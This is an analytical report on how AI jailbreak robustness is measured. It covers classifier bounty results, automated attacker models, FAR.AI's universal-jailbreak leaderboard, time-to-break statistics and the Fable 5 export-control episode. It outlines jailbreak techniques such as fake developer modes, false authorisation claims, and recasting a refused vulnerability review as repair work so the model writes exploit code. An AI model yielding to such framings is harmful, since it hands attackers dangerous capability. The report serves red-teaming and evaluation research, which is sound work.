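Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are filters that check what users send to a model and what it writes back. Anthropic trains them on artificial examples generated from a written list of permitted and forbidden content. Their history is unusually well documented, and it shows what happened to a 0% attack success rate as testing became more demanding.

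*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the first large test, in which people attacked a prototype guarding Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Testers were offered up to $15,000 for one jailbreak that would get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. About 183 people actively took part over two months. The researchers estimate that they spent 4,720 hours in total (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417).

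The universal jailbreak rate was 0% because none of the testers' 113 reports answered all ten questions with even half the detail that a model without safeguards would give. The test was fairly demanding, since the testers knew how the system was built and could resubmit after learning which of their answers had passed.

The zero had two qualifications. First, the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, so nobody could have deployed it. Second, the zero excluded partial successes. Nine reports answered more than six of the questions at the half-detail standard, and more than 30 answered the easiest question. The technology blogger Simon Willison was disappointed that the contest rewarded only universal jailbreaks, since one that worked on some of the questions would also reveal a worrying gap. Sharma and colleagues reply in effect that a non-expert would need reliable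 answers to nearly every question to build a weapon. They also found that many of the best reports had exploited the grading, for instance with very long answers that gained marks by their length.

Anthropic then built a version that raised the refusal rate by only 0.38 percentage points, and in February 2025 it opened a public challenge to get the model to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. Anthropic's announcement, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), reports that 339 people spent about 3,700 hours on the challenge. Nobody got the model to answer all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two, one of them with a universal jailbreak. If the challenge had ended on the fifth day, the result would have been another 0%.

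The public challenge differed from the invited testers' attempt in several ways, so the two results are not directly comparable. The challenge had fewer questions and an automatic grader that gave immediate feedback, and the prototype that the invited testers attacked had a very high refusal rate, which probably made it harder to break. Anthropic also points out that it left the classifiers unchanged throughout the challenge, whereas in real use it could have investigated suspicious accounts and updated the classifiers.

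*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., January 2026) reports tests of the older design and three successors. It counts an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if the attack gets answers to more than five of eight questions, and as universal if it gets answers to all eight, in both cases with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers.

| System | Queries by testers | High-risk vulnerabilities | Universal jailbreaks found in the bounty programme |
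|---|---|---|---|
| Older design | 695,000 | 13 | 4 |
| Single classifier that sees both sides of the conversation | 226,000 | 2 | 1 |
| Two-stage version | 569,000 | 5 | 0 |
| Final version | 198,000 | 1 | 0 |

The final version uses much less compute and refuses only 0.05% of real traffic. Testers found no universal jailbreaks in 198,000 queries, but this is weak evidence that it is more robust than the older design. At the older design's rate of four per 695,000 queries, testers would find 1.1 on average in 198,000 queries, and none about 32% of the time. Finding only one high-risk vulnerability is slightly better evidence of improvement, because the older rate would yield 3.7 on average, and one or none 12% of the time. These calculations treat queries as independent, which they aren't, so the real uncertainty is larger.

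The two-stage version also had a zero in the bounty programme, after nearly three times as many queries. But Cunningham and colleagues mention in a footnote that experts outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for it, with substantial effort and automated tools. The final version may well be stronger, but its bounty result alone can't show that it would withstand attacks by the same experts.

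Automated attacks have also got past Constitutional Classifiers. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* describes one from the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests AI models. This is the same attack that later reduced Opus 4.6's performance by only 2%. It raised the average score of answers to a set of harmful biology questions from 0% to 25.5%, and to 68% when combined with basic prompting techniques. Anthropic confirmed that the attack would have met its bounty programme's standard for a universal jailbreak.

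This case supports both sides of the argument about realistic attackers. UK AISI says the method took months to develop, and a researcher at a leading company needed several weeks to reproduce it even with help. The classifiers are meant to stop much less skilled people, most of whom could not have done this. But a few specialists did get from 0% to a universal jailbreak, and Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* acknowledges that no AI system on the market has perfectly robust defences.

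### Attackers that are themselves AI models

The conclusion that nobody can automate adaptive attacks now looks out of date. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (December 2025) describes an attacker, trained by reinforcement learning, that looked for weaknesses in the company's browser agent. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (July 2026) describes a much stronger one. OpenAI trained GPT-Red against a group of defending models that were learning at the same time, and the training used about as much computing power as some of the company's largest post-training runs.

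OpenAI compared GPT-Red with human red-teamers on a replica of Dziemian and colleagues' prompt injection contest, with GPT-5.1 as the target. GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios and the humans in 13%. In a comparison nine months earlier, humans had collectively beaten the best automated search by 100% to 69%. The two comparisons used different models and scenarios, and OpenAI doesn't say how many attempts each side made, so the size of the reversal is uncertain. Still, a 0% from human testers alone is now weaker evidence of robustness than it was in 2025.

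GPT-Red broke nearly every model that OpenAI tried it on, including GPT-5.5. OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6 Sol, which fails on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections. OpenAI reports that the model's ordinary capabilities did not suffer, so GPT-5.6 Sol probably did not achieve this by refusing more work.

This is a large improvement, but 0.05% is the success rate per attempt, so an attacker who makes about 1,400 independent attempts still has a 50% chance of succeeding at least once.

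The order of events matters more, because GPT-Red had finished its training before OpenAI used it to train GPT-5.6 Sol, so the defender moved second. GPT-Red can still revise an attack after seeing a response, but it never learned from thousands of failed attacks on this model. *Chasing Moving Targets with* (2025) warns that attackers and defenders trained in isolation overfit to each other's flaws. OpenAI reduced this risk by training GPT-Red against many defenders and by measuring the 0.05% in scenarios kept out of its training. A more convincing test would be to train GPT-Red further against GPT-5.6 Sol and see whether the rate rises again.

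Outsiders can't run that test. *OpenAI built GPT-Red to hack its own AI, and hid it* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI considers the attacker too dangerous to release. That seems sensible, but it means the evidence for the 0.05% figure comes from the company whose model it describes.

### What makes a 0% credible

A failed attack is stronger evidence of security when the testers would likely have succeeded if a weakness existed. Showing that the same attacks work on a weaker system is one of several ways testers can make a 0% more believable.

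Red-teamers should document their effort, including what didn't work. Tramèr and colleagues suspect that defenders kept running poor adaptive tests partly because earlier papers showed only the final, successful attack and not how researchers found it. Without details of the effort, a statement that experts found no jailbreak is almost impossible to evaluate. Cunningham and colleagues published the number of queries, hours and vulnerabilities for their final version, so readers can work out that its result of zero is compatible with little improvement.

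The testers also need to know how the defence works. Attack success against MELON rose from 76% to 95% when the attackers had this knowledge, which gives some idea of how much an uninformed test can miss. It also helps if the testers didn't build the defence. The creators of the 13 image defences knew exactly how they worked and still failed to break them. Builders have an obvious reason to stop looking once an attack fails, while a bounty encourages outsiders to keep trying.

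Finally, the success rate should have levelled off as testers put in more effort. This is harder to establish when the rate is zero, because it has been flat from the start. The public challenge also stayed at zero for five days. Testers can instead track partial success, such as the largest number of questions that any single jailbreak has got the model to answer. If that number is still rising when the test ends, the testers probably just ran out of time. The zero is much stronger evidence of robustness if the number stopped rising long before then, despite new testers and new methods.

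The new methods are essential because a single method can stop finding weaknesses well before it has found them all. The search attack in *The Attacker Moves Second* usually stopped improving after 100 to 200 of its 800 queries. Someone who saw only that attack's results might have concluded that about 30% of the 29 shared scenarios were safe, but people broke all of them.

A system's design can also make a 0% credible. Some agents decide on all their actions before they read any untrusted text, so an instruction hidden in that text can't add a new action. The researchers left these designs out of their tests because the attacks were guaranteed to fail in most of the chosen scenarios. However, such an agent can't do tasks in which the right action depends on what it reads, such as following the instructions in an email from the user's manager.

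## If every system can be broken, what still tells them apart?

A system that anyone can break in minutes and a system that only specialists can break after a day's work may both have an attack success rate of 100%. A developer who turns the first kind into the second has made real progress, but the rate will still be 100%.

### Two results that both amount to 100%

In May 2026, Struppek and colleagues tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro through its official API. The model refused every harmful request they sent directly, so its ASR without a jailbreak was 0%. They then tried three attacks, none of which needed advanced technical skill.

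| Attack | ASR | Attacker's time |
|---|---|---|
| Public jailbreak that imitates a developer test mode | 100% | About 15 minutes |
| False claim of special authorisation | 99.6% | About 45 minutes |
| Fake safety assessment inserted into the model's response | 99.6% | About 150 minutes |

These attacks had nearly the same success rates, but the slowest took ten times as long as the quickest. The public jailbreak was quick because someone else had already developed it. It had circulated on social media as an attack on the model's predecessor, DeepSeek-V3.2, and it worked on V4-Pro without changes.

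The scores also can't show whether DeepSeek's safeguards have improved since early 2025, when Cisco reported an ASR of 100% for DeepSeek R1. The two tests used different attacks, and both results are at or near the top of the scale. The reused jailbreak does show that DeepSeek had left at least one publicly known weakness unfixed.

The other result comes from the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which the UK government's AISI published in December 2025. The report describes universal jailbreaks for every system whose safeguards AISI had tested, a per-system ASR of 100%. The jailbreaks produced answers almost as accurate as those of a similarly capable model without safeguards.

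But some systems take far more effort to break than others. Finding a universal jailbreak for biological misuse took 10 minutes of expert time on one leading model and more than 7 hours, about 40 times as long, on another released six months later. The tester used an already public attack on the earlier model but had to develop a new one for the later model.

AISI doesn't name the two models, so the increase may reflect a difference between companies rather than one company's progress. Biology is also one of the most heavily defended areas. Davies, who works on AISI's red team, calls time-to-break a "pretty rough metric" and gives the example of a model that took about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse but about 10 minutes for other harmful requests. In another comparison, between recent models from different companies, one took about 30 minutes to jailbreak and the other about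 five hours.

In data from a public competition, AISI found that models' capability explained only about 10% of the variation in their robustness. It attributes the strength of safeguards mostly to how much effort companies put into them.

AISI had not published a second edition of the report by late November 2026, but its work on GPT-5.6 suggests that the basic pattern has persisted. The security vendor Penligent, citing OpenAI's system card, reports that AISI found universal jailbreaks for cyber misuse in every round of pre-release testing, some within hours. OpenAI reproduced and mitigated those attacks before release, though AISI expected further red-teaming to find similar ones.

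### How FAR.AI compared four models

FAR.AI's leaderboard is meant to measure differences that a per-system ASR doesn't show. Timm and colleagues counted the universal jailbreaks they found for each model and estimated what the search would cost an attacker.

They started with 67 building blocks, mostly adapted from public sources. These include 23 core strategies for presenting a harmful request and additions such as personas, encodings and scripted follow-up messages. The blocks can be combined in more than 100 million ways. The team tested 1,000 random combinations and another 500 that one experienced red-teamer put together. Both sets were spread roughly evenly across the 23 core strategies.

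The attack goals were 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Half were technical requests that would be dangerous whatever the stated reason, and half expressed a harmful intent more openly. Running every attack on every request would have cost too much, so the team used a staged filter, applied separately to each model and domain:

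1. Every attack faced eight requests per domain and had to succeed on at least four.
2. The survivors faced 24 different requests from that domain and had to succeed on at least half.
3. The remaining attacks faced all 72 requests in the domain. Those that succeeded on at least 75% counted as universal jailbreaks.

The first stage probably discards few real universal jailbreaks. An attack with a true success rate of 75% has about a 3% chance of succeeding on fewer than four of eight requests. Errors by the automatic judge, discussed earlier, are a bigger concern.

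| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert-built attacks | Average cost per jailbreak found by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 (6.3%) | 385 (77%) | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 (1.8%) | 231 (46%) | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | None found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | None found |

If ASR were measured per system, Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro would both score 100%. But the counts show that Gemini was considerably harder to break, with both random and expert-built attacks. The two kinds of attack also exposed largely the same weak domains, with a rank correlation of 0.93 across the ten model-domain combinations (two models, five domains). The expert seems to have exploited the same weaknesses more efficiently rather than finding new kinds.

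Counting by domain also shows changes that would not appear in a single score. Grok 4.5 no longer had Grok 4.3's universal jailbreaks for biology, but it had a similar or greater number in each of the other four domains.

### What the dollar figures mean

The $58 and $278 figures are averages, calculated by dividing the money spent on each model by the number of universal jailbreaks found. They imply that the whole random search cost about $3,700 for Grok 4.5 and $5,000 for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

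An attacker needs only one jailbreak, though, and many of the 63 may be minor variations of one idea. Timm and colleagues therefore also estimate what an attacker would spend to find the first one. This attacker picks attacks at random, tries each on eight requests, and runs a longer test on those that succeed at least half the time. The longer test uses 103 requests, enough to distinguish a success rate of 85% from one of 75% with reasonable confidence. The expected cost is roughly:

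cost ≈ price per attempt × attempts per attack × number of attacks tried × correction for near-duplicates

The two methods can give very different costs. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's launch announcement, puts the cost of a universal cyber jailbreak for Grok 4.5 at $24 by the first method, the lowest of any domain for that model. By the second method, the cost is $206, the highest of the four domains in which Grok 4.5 had any universal jailbreaks. The ranking of models is much more stable. When Timm and colleagues varied the assumptions of the second method, Grok stayed cheapest, Gemini second, and the other two most expensive.

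### Where the $14,200 bound comes from

Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol have no finite average cost per jailbreak, because there were zero jailbreaks to divide by. For these models, Timm and colleagues use the rule of three to report a cost of more than $14,200.

For 1,000 failed attacks, the rule gives an upper limit of about three working attacks in 1,000. At that rate, an attacker would try an average of 334 attacks before finding one that worked. Testing each on 103 requests would take about 34,000 attempts, so a total cost of $14,200 works out to an average of about 41 cents per attempt.

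FAR.AI interprets the bound as the least an attacker would have to spend, with 95% confidence, if a universal jailbreak exists. That interpretation is too strong, because 334 is the average number of attacks needed to find one that works. If three in 1,000 attacks work, an attacker has a 10% chance of finding one within the first 35, at about a tenth of the cost.

The published figure also doesn't fit the formula well. If almost every attack fails a first test of eight attempts, an attacker who drops the failures there should have a bound of around $1,100, about 13 times lower than one who always makes 103 attempts. Yet the paper gives $14,200 for both. It also gives the same figure for every model and domain without a universal jailbreak, although the formula depends on each model's price.

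Even if the arithmetic were perfect, the bound would depend on how much testing FAR.AI did, so it wouldn't be an estimate of the cost of breaking Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. Ten thousand failed attacks would have raised it to about $142,000 without any change to the models. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro have the same $14,200 bound for biology, where random search found nothing, but that doesn't show that their biology safeguards are as good as Fable 5's.

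The true cost could be much higher, or even infinite by this method if none of the 100 million combinations worked. It could also be much lower for an attacker who uses a different method. AISI's experts found several universal cyber jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 before launch, but FAR.AI found none for GPT-5.6 Sol days after its release. OpenAI had mitigated the reported attacks by then, so the results don't necessarily conflict. But they suggest that random combinations of known techniques are a poor guide to what experts can do against a strong model.

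The claim that the cost of breaking a model varies "over a hundredfold" needs care because it compares an average cost per jailbreak found with a lower bound on the cost of finding one. Grok 4.5 was clearly much easier to break with these attacks than Fable 5, but we can't determine from the data by what factor.

### Systems tied at zero

The leaderboard separates two weak models from each other and from two strong ones, but it can't rank the strong ones. After 1,000 failed attacks on each, Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol could both be vulnerable to one random attack in 500, or one of them to only one in a million. FAR.AI also found no universal jailbreaks for their predecessors, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Because of this floor effect, the test can't show whether Anthropic's or OpenAI's safeguards improved from one model to the next.

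The same study also shows that the two models' defences work differently. When Timm and colleagues sent the harmful requests without a jailbreak, the API blocked 100% of those sent to Fable 5 before the model produced anything. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the API blocked most biology and cyber requests but at most 20% in any other domain, so most refusals in those other domains came from the model itself. Fable 5 appears to have an extra layer of protection there, but this test can't show how much harder the model is to break as a result.

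A more direct remedy is to use stronger attacks. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports how well several models resisted two sets of known prompt injections. One set targets connectors, which link a model to outside services, and the other uses stronger attacks on search and function calls. The table shows attack success rates converted from the published resistance scores.

| Model | ASR, connectors | ASR, search and function calls |
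|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 35.1% | 57.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.9% | 43.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.2% | 30.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | Not reported |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.0% | 9.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.0% | 5.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.1% | 10.3% |

The connector attacks leave almost nothing to measure after GPT-5.2. The stronger attacks show that GPT-5.4 was still quite vulnerable and that the models have improved a lot since. They also separate the three GPT-5.6 models, of which Terra, a cheaper model than Sol, has the lowest ASR. Similarly, when OpenAI's older tests for disallowed content had become "relatively saturated", it built new ones from conversations that existing models had handled badly.

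### What the leaderboard leaves out

FAR.AI also chose not to use stronger, adaptive attacks. Timm and colleagues explain that an adaptive search is practical for a handful of requests but not for the many combinations and requests in their test. They acknowledge that adaptive attacks can be especially effective against the most robust models, where static attacks tend to stop making progress. FAR.AI's Adam Gleave said explicitly in an interview for The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?* that this is not the hardest possible test.

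That choice is reasonable for a minimum standard. FAR.AI wants to know whether developers have defended against low-effort, widely available techniques. A model that fails against them needs better safeguards, regardless of what an adaptive attacker could do. The omission matters much more for the models that passed.

*A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026), from the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, used four families of automated attack and 7,826 harmful requests. The two models stopped almost all the static attacks that disguise a request, and most of the remaining successes came from attacks that adapted over several rounds. These successes were on individual requests, so they don't contradict FAR.AI's finding of no universal jailbreaks. But they suggest that FAR.AI tested the two models mainly where they are strongest.

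An adaptive test might therefore narrow the gap between the strong and weak models, or reveal a large gap between the two strong ones. It could also take more queries per jailbreak than random search, because each adaptive search uses many queries. We can't tell from the static results which of these would happen.

### Time-to-break as survival data

Suppose a company pays five red-teamers to attack each of three systems for up to ten hours each. Some find a universal jailbreak and some run out of time. Medical researchers have the same problem when some patients are still alive at the end of a survival study. They call those patients' survival times censored, because they know only that each time is longer than the period they observed.

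Leaving out the unsuccessful red-teamers, or counting them as if they had succeeded at ten hours, would make the system look easier to break than it was. If the chance of success is the same in every hour, the best simple estimate of the average time needed to break the system is the total time all the red-teamers spent divided by the number of breaks.

| System | Results | Total time | Breaks | Estimated average time to break |
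|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Broken after 1, 2, 3, 5 and 9 hours | 20 hours | 5 | 4 hours |
| B | Broken after 4 and 8 hours; three red-teamers ran out of time | 42 hours | 2 | 21 hours |
| C | All five red-teamers ran out of time | 50 hours | 0 | At least 17 hours (95% confidence) |

Systems A and B both have a per-system ASR of 100%, but B appears to take about five times as long to break. If we ignored the three censored times, B's average would be only 6 hours.

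System C's lower limit of about 17 hours comes from the rule of three, which divides the 50 hours of testing by 3. This is below the estimate for B, so C's perfect record doesn't prove that it is harder to break. If a fourth system also survived 50 hours, it would have the same limit, and the company would have no basis for ranking it against C. Testing C for another 450 hours without a successful attack would raise its limit to about 167 hours, but that would still be a lower limit.

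According to HEAL Security, Anthropic said that an external bug bounty for Fable 5 had found no universal jailbreaks in over 1,000 hours of testing. If the chance of success was constant, that result puts the average time to find one above roughly 330 hours. In Anthropic's public challenge in February 2025, participants found one universal jailbreak in about 3,700 hours. The bounty result is therefore compatible with Fable 5 being easier to break than the system in that challenge, although other evidence may well point the other way. The two programmes also had different testers and rules.

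The same reasoning shows how uncertain AISI's factor of 40 is. If we treat 10 minutes and 7 hours as one observation each and again assume a constant chance of success, the 95% confidence interval for the true ratio runs from about 1 to about 1,600. The later model was probably harder to break, especially since the tester had to invent a new attack, but two observations are too few to estimate how much harder it was.

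Assuming a constant chance of success is often a mistake. Red-teamers usually try public jailbreaks first, so many breaks may happen in the first few minutes. If those attacks fail, success may become unlikely until someone has a new idea. Reporting the share of red-teamers who still haven't succeeded by various times is safer because it doesn't require the assumption. For system B, that share is 80% after four hours and 60% after eight.

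The reason people stop also matters. If everyone stops at ten hours because the contract ends, the censored times are easy to interpret. But in an open contest, the people who give up are probably the ones making the least progress, and treating them as typical makes the system look easier to break than it is for the average contestant.

### What time and money fail to measure

Time and cost are more informative than a saturated ASR, but they depend on the attacker as well as the system. In FAR.AI's test, an expert-built attack was 12 times as likely as a random one to be a universal jailbreak on Grok 4.5, and 26 times as likely on Gemini 3.1 Pro. AISI's expert took seven hours to develop an attack, and AISI expects that a novice would need far longer to develop a similar one. A time-to-break figure is hard to use unless readers know who did the testing and how much experience they had with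 the company's safeguards.

FAR.AI's dollar figures cover only what the attacker pays to use the model. They are for an attacker who already has FAR.AI's toolkit, so they exclude the labour of building it, and they don't account for the possibility that the provider will ban the attacker's accounts. A provider might well notice an attacker who sent 34,000 requests about weapons and hacking to its hosted model. The real cost of a random search could therefore be well above the published figures.

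The formula also multiplies everything by the model's price, so a price change makes the model appear more or less secure even if its safeguards stay the same. If a developer doubled its API prices, for example, its model would appear twice as expensive to break. Counting attempts avoids this problem, and a tester can convert the count into dollars at current prices when a decision depends on what an attacker can afford.

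Automation also makes older figures in expert hours harder to interpret. OpenAI used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on an A100, a common AI chip, to search automatically for universal jailbreaks of GPT-5.6. At one dollar an hour, that would cost about 50 times FAR.AI's $14,200 bound. Few attackers could match this search today, but it would cost less as computing gets cheaper and search methods improve. An attack that takes an expert seven hours might later take a program one night and no expert time.

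The biggest limitation of both measures is that they describe the first break and leave out how much work it takes to copy a published one. The 10-minute result in AISI's comparison and the 15-minute attack on DeepSeek-V4-Pro both relied on work that others had already done and shared. Whoever first wrote the DeepSeek jailbreak may have spent days on it, but that difficulty no longer protects the model because other people can reuse the jailbreak.

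How much the time to a first break matters depends on whether the developer can respond. The provider of a hosted model can block a published jailbreak for all users, so seven hours of expert work may give an attacker only a few days of access. As Struppek and colleagues point out, nobody can patch the copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. Even if those copies take a very long time to break, the protection is only temporary. A tester should also report how long the attack keeps working.

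## When does a successful jailbreak matter?

A jailbreak can work every time and still give an attacker nothing they couldn't get from other tools. In June 2026, a report of one successful jailbreak led to US export controls on Claude Fable 5. Much of the dispute that followed was about how much the jailbreak added beyond what other tools already offered.

### How Fable 5 went offline

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share an underlying model, which is better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled human experts. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a few partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's defensive cybersecurity programme, could use it.

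| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| June 9 | Anthropic releases both models |
| June 11 | Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, tells Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent that Amazon researchers have jailbroken Fable 5 |
| June 12 | The Commerce Department imposes export controls, and Anthropic suspends both models for all users |
| June 26 | The government lets some US organisations use Mythos 5 again |
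| June 30 | The government lifts the controls |
| July 1 | Fable 5 returns worldwide |

*The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon had already told Anthropic about the jailbreak. Jassy then mentioned it to White House officials on a call scheduled to discuss something else, and they encouraged him to tell Bessent. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), at least five other companies called senior officials that evening or the next morning.

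The order barred all foreign nationals from using the models, including those living in the US and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it suspended access for everyone.

The two sides describe that Friday differently. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early in the day trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, and didn't explain the threat. A person familiar with the government's thinking blamed Anthropic's "lack of seriousness" and said the company could have avoided the order by moving to fix the jailbreak or pausing access.

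The jailbreak was probably not the only reason for the order. Anthropic and the administration had already fought over military use of the company's models. Herrera and Nolan also cite a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. Officials had lost trust in Anthropic after it offered an earlier Mythos model to about 50 organisations beyond the 111 the government had approved. Senator Mark Warner, quoted in CyberScoop, questioned whether objective security concerns were behind the decision.

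### What Amazon's researchers obtained

*The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, by Luta Security founder Katie Moussouris, describes Amazon's report, which Anthropic had shown her. She believed at the time that she was the only outside expert to have read it. The researchers used open-source code with known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security issues but cooperated when the researchers presented the task as ordinary repair work. They then took several manual steps to turn its output into scripts that test whether the repairs work.

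According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the model identified several vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. This code may be the same thing Moussouris describes, because a common way to test a repair is to run the attack and check that it now fails.

Anthropic then tested whether weaker models could do the same. Many found the same flaws, including GPT-5.5, Kimi K2.7 and Anthropic's own Opus 4.8. Every model it tested, even the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration.

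This is good evidence that the specific results in Amazon's report added little risk, but weaker evidence about the jailbreak itself. If even Haiku 4.5 can write the exploit, the task is too easy to show what a stronger model could do. The same ceiling effect makes a 100% ASR uninformative. The jailbreak would matter more if it could also get Fable 5 to find flaws that weaker models miss. Anthropic says the technique exposed no capabilities unique to Mythos, but it doesn't describe a test on harder code.

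The government seems to have been worried about this. Officials maintained that the bypass unlocked dangerous capabilities, and Axios's sources said Amazon had reached parts of the Mythos model that threatened national security. One official said the administration didn't see other companies' models as national security threats, because they were less capable than Mythos. An official who reasons this way will care more about what else the model could do once its safeguards had failed than about what the researchers found.

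Amazon has said very little. Its spokesperson told reporters that governments often ask the company about security risks and that it doesn't share the details. Jassy had also told Bessent that he was concerned about the cyber capabilities of all the leading models, including other developers' models. Amazon has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, so it had a financial reason not to exaggerate. That makes it more likely that its warning was sincere, but it doesn't show how serious the jailbreak was.

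Most independent experts who spoke publicly sided with Anthropic. Moussouris called the reported behaviour the most valuable thing an AI model can do for defenders, and dozens of security professionals signed an open letter against the controls. Moussouris's opinion deserves more weight than theirs because she had read the report and, by her account, her colleagues had not. However, she spent years negotiating exemptions from export controls for this kind of defensive work, so she isn't a neutral observer.

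The government may also have acted on more than one success. Anthropic understood that officials had received one potential jailbreak, but *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), refers to reports that researchers at Amazon and several other companies had jailbroken the model. On June 26, CNAS still considered the severity unresolved.

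Lifting the controls didn't resolve the dispute either. Anthropic had disputed the danger but also blocked the technique, so officials could lift the order without conceding that they had been wrong. In a statement quoted in the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76*, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said only that the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5".

### Why one success is not enough for a recall

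No developer can currently offer safeguards that nobody can bypass, which is what officials wanted according to press accounts that Herrera and Nolan cite. UK AISI has found universal jailbreaks in every system whose safeguards it tested, and limited jailbreaks are easier to find. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* describes a proof by Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at NIST, that no finite set of safeguards can resist every possible prompt.

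On the day of the order, Anthropic argued in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* that recalling models over one narrow jailbreak would essentially halt all new releases by leading developers. This seems right, because if one success is enough for a recall, the test is a per-system ASR, which every model fails.

Acting quickly still has some merit, because criminals with access to Mythos-level hacking skills could have done serious harm during two weeks of careful analysis. But Anthropic told officials on the same day that other models could produce the same results, and running the task on one or two of them would have quickly tested that claim.

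CNAS recommends that the government set up a permanent process for such cases. Officials would reproduce the attack, try variants of it, test it on other companies' models, and only then choose a response that matches the risk. Testing variants would have been especially useful here because it could have shown whether the technique also worked on harder code.

### Minor, narrow harmful and universal jailbreaks

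Anthropic grades a jailbreak by the kind of behaviour it unblocks. The company deliberately sets Fable 5's classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless as well as the dangerous ones, and calls this extra zone of probably harmless requests the safety margin. The margin was much wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier Anthropic model.

- A minor jailbreak gets past the classifiers but reaches only the safety margin, or sometimes behaviour that is ambiguous.
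- A narrow harmful jailbreak unblocks a specific harmful behaviour. Anthropic usually considers its severity low to moderate, because the attacker can do little else with it.
- A universal jailbreak unblocks a whole class of harmful behaviours.

If testers count every bypass as a success, an attack in any of these grades can have an ASR of 100%. If they count only harmful answers, a minor jailbreak that works every time can have an ASR of 0%.

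Anthropic considered all the jailbreaks of Fable 5 reported by June 30 to be minor. Its June 12 statement had called the jailbreak that led to the order "narrow", meaning limited, not the more serious grade of "narrow harmful".

Whether "minor" is correct depends on where Anthropic draws its lines. After Fable 5 returned, Anthropic published a list of four categories of cybersecurity work:

- prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware;
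- high-risk dual use, such as developing exploits or finding flaws that other widely available models can't easily find;
- low-risk dual use, such as finding flaws that other models can already find;
- benign use, such as debugging.

On this list, finding the flaws in Amazon's test code was low-risk because weaker models could find them too. But exploit development is high-risk even when other models can write the same exploit, and Fable 5 wrote one exploit demonstration. Anthropic calls the episode a borderline case that involved only routine defensive work, but someone who applied the list literally could classify the jailbreak as "narrow harmful".

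The list also helps explain why the margin has to be wide. A request to look for flaws in code can be high-risk or low-risk depending on how hard the flaws are to find, which nobody knows in advance.

### What the "over 99%" figure covers

Anthropic trained a new classifier to stop the behaviour described in Amazon's report, and says it blocks the specific technique in over 99% of cases. That means an ASR below 1%, but only for one static attack that Anthropic already knew about. The classifier targets a behaviour rather than a fixed wording, so it probably stops some variations too. The figure doesn't show how many, and a determined attacker would start by changing the technique.

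Anthropic doesn't say how many cases it tested or how they differed, so we can't tell from the figure how much an attacker would gain by trying repeatedly. Anthropic also says that what still gets through isn't detailed enough to help an attacker.

Resilient Cyber writes that the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) independently verified the figure. Anthropic says only that CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they are "extraordinarily strong". CAISI's agreement is significant because CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which had issued the order, but this is Anthropic's description of that agreement.

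When the classifier blocks a request, Opus 4.8 answers instead. Opus 4.8 is one of the models that could find the same vulnerabilities and write the same exploit demonstration, so a blocked attacker may get much the same help unless Opus 4.8's own safeguards also block the request. The new classifier may therefore have cut the technique's ASR against Fable 5 to almost zero without changing much for the attacker. If the technique also worked on harder code, the classifier would be far more valuable, because it would keep attackers from using abilities that Opus 4.8 doesn't have.

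Anthropic acknowledges that the classifier also blocks harmless coding requests more often. Moussouris had predicted that any attempt to remove this behaviour would make the model worse for defenders, and later complained of "trigger-happy guardrails".

### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

The episode showed that developers and governments had no common way to describe how bad a jailbreak is. Anthropic began drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. It outlined four criteria on June 30 and then published a fuller draft, the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale. Its five levels run from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical), and each is meant to be several times as serious as the one below.

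| Axis | What it measures | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Widely available tools can do the same | Expert-level output, or a large speed-up for experts |
| Breadth | How many different targets and tasks the technique works on | A single vulnerability | Many targets or types of attack |
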